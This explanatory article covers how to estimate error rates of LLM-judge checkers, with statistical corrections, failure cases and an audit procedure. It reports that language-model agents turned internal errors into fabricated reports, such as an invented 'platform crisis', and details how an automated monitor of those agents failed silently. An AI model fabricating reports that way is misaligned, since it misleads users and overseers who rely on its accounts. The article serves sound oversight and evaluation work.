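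Several recent papers recommend or use the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval, and gives a way to allocate the labelling work that narrows the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model's judgements of whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. In a labelled sample, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It then classified 65,704 pairs.

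To calculate an interval, the researchers drew a new random sample of the papers, with repeats allowed, varied the two error rates to reflect chance, and applied the formula. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of results. The interval therefore includes uncertainty in the model's error rates as well as in the pairs it judged.

An alternative, PPI++, starts with the error rate that people found in a labelled sample of claims. It adjusts this rate by adding the checker's flag rate on all claims minus its flag rate on the sample (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If people judged 8% of the sample false, and the checker flagged 11% of the sample but 10% of all claims, the full adjustment gives an estimate of 8 + (10 − 11) = 7%. The method can also reduce the adjustment when the checker's flags don't match people's judgments well.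 It needs labels for each model under evaluation, while the Rogan-Gladen formula can reuse old labels if the checker makes errors at the same rates on every model.

### When the correction fails

Small samples are the most common problem. If the railway measures specificity on 50 true claims and the checker passes 48, the estimate is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99%. With 10% of claims flagged, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 10%. With 960 passes out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 5.4% and 8.0%, ignoring any uncertainty about sensitivity. In the study of product recommendations, one of the two error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue came out below zero.

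The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it also amplifies errors when the checker is weak. With the railway's checker, a one-point error in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 1.2 points. With a checker that is right 60% of the time on both true and false claims, the same error moves the estimate by 5 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

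The correction formula doesn't help when a checker flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or less, whatever the checker's specificity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored customer transactions handled by agents and caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it raised no flags, but people confirmed 23 defects. For batches with some flags, the paper suggests that the true rate was three to six times the flagged rate, but only as a rough illustration, because nobody had measured the judge's specificity.

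A checker's error rates can also change with the model whose claims are being checked. The counts in the labelling study show this for GPT-5-mini, which was told to flag false content. Its sensitivity was 84% on the answers of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but its specificity was 91% on Llama's answers and 78% on Mistral's. It flagged 53.7% of Mistral's answers, while the human annotator found errors in 51.0%. Correcting the flagged rate with the error rates measured on Llama gives 59.3%, which is further from the human figure than the uncorrected rate.

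The most serious failure occurs when the checker and the people who label the claims rely on the same faulty record, because the calculation can't reveal the mistake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and 20 of those repeat a mistake in the fare conditions. The checker flags 72 of the other 80 and passes all 20. If the labelers use the same fare conditions, they will mark the 20 as true and report a sensitivity of 72/80, or 90%, when the real figure is 72%. The corrected error rate will then be 8% instead of 10%, and labeling more claims won't fix it.

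Seeing the checker's verdict can also lead labellers to repeat its mistakes. In the study of product recommendations, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and according to the paper this may have influenced the answers.

### An observer that mistook its sample for the file

A checker can also fail for ordinary software reasons. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automatic observer for a system in which language-model agents write regular reports for a user. The agents had sometimes turned an internal error into a convincing falsehood. In one case, they read an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that had not happened. Every morning, the observer uses five fixed rules to search the reports for signs of such cases, such as error codes. If a rule finds a match, a language model reads the report and gives a verdict.

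In its first week, the observer wrongly reported that a file was truncated. It had read only the first 2,000 characters, which ended in the middle of a word. A person opened the file and found it intact.

Wu then made two changes. The observer now reads the beginning and end of a long file, with a marker where it left text out, and the model is told about the gap. The model must also quote its evidence, and a program discards any quotation that does not appear in the file. The marker addresses the cause of this error. The quotation check alone might not have prevented it, because a word cut off at the end of a sample still matches part of the whole word in the file.

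A log of the checker's work would have made the mistake easy to diagnose. For each verdict, it should contain the exact text the checker read, the position of that text in the file, the versions of the record and the checker, the search terms, and the evidence for the verdict. An entry reading "characters 1 to 2,000 of 9,400" next to the verdict "truncated" would have shown a reviewer that the checker had read only part of the file. The surrounding software should write both this log and the assistant's.

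Wu lists ten failures of the observer itself, including these:

- For five days it scanned three jobs that were switched off, while its daily runs reported success.
- For about two months, its own automated tests added invented failures to the history it used as evidence.
- When the model rejected an accusation with 90% confidence, the software attached the 90% to the accusation.
- If the observer could not save its daily report, it recorded the run as successful.

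People found the ten errors by reading the observer's reports critically, tracing its data and reviewing its code. The observer's ordinary operation exposed none of them. The paper's first draft listed only eight, and comparing it with the history of code changes turned up the other two.

In testing, the observer's fixed rules caught all six known examples of false reports but none of four new kinds, and they wrongly flagged none of four sound reports. Four sound reports are too few to establish specificity, the share of sound reports a checker passes, since a checker with a specificity of only 47% would still pass all four about 5% of the time. In 12 days of live use the observer flagged nothing, so Wu reports the share of correct flags as undefined, following a rule set before reading the data.

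A checker that flags nothing may be broken, as may a logger that records nothing. Wu's later reviews found a program that reported an audit log as valid after someone had deleted the entire log. Planted errors can help detect such failures, although they are a poor way to estimate sensitivity. Each day, the railway can give the checker a few claims that it is known to be able to flag, and investigate if it passes one. Wu runs a similar test, switching off one rule at a time and confirming that the observer then misses the example that depends on that rule.

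This is a study of one system by the person who runs it. Claude helped build the observer and also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The reported failures are still informative, because Wu had little reason to invent faults in the observer.

### A procedure for checking the checker

Suppose that the railway's assistant makes 10,000 claims in a month, and the checker flags 1,000 and passes 9,000.

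1. **Sample both groups at random.** Staff draw 300 flagged and 600 passed claims, because missed errors appear only among the passed ones.
2. **Judge the claims from primary evidence.** The reviewers look at the executed calls, the reservation database and the fare conditions in force that day, without seeing the checker's verdict. For some claims they also consult a source the checker did not use, such as the staff who set the fares. A second person judges part of the sample to show how often reviewers disagree.
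3. **Scale the counts up to the whole month.** The reviewers find that 189 of the 300 flagged claims (63%) and 5 of the 600 passed claims are false. That implies about 630 false claims among the flags and 75 among the passes, or 705 in total. The true error rate is therefore about 7.1%, the sensitivity is 630/705 = 89%, and the specificity is 96%. Counting directly from the samples would give a sensitivity of 189/194 = 97%, because the samples contain far too many flagged claims.
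4. **Calculate intervals.** Five errors in 600 passed claims are compatible with anywhere from about 32 to 174 missed errors in the month. The sensitivity could therefore be as low as 78% or as high as 95%. Allowing for chance in both samples, the error rate lies between about 6% and 8%. Reviewing more passed claims would narrow these ranges the most.
5. **Repeat after a change.** If the checker flags 12% of claims the next month, the formula gives an error rate of 9.4%, provided that the checker's own error rates are still the same. Staff need a new sample if the railway changes the assistant's model, the checker or the records, or if customers start asking about something new.
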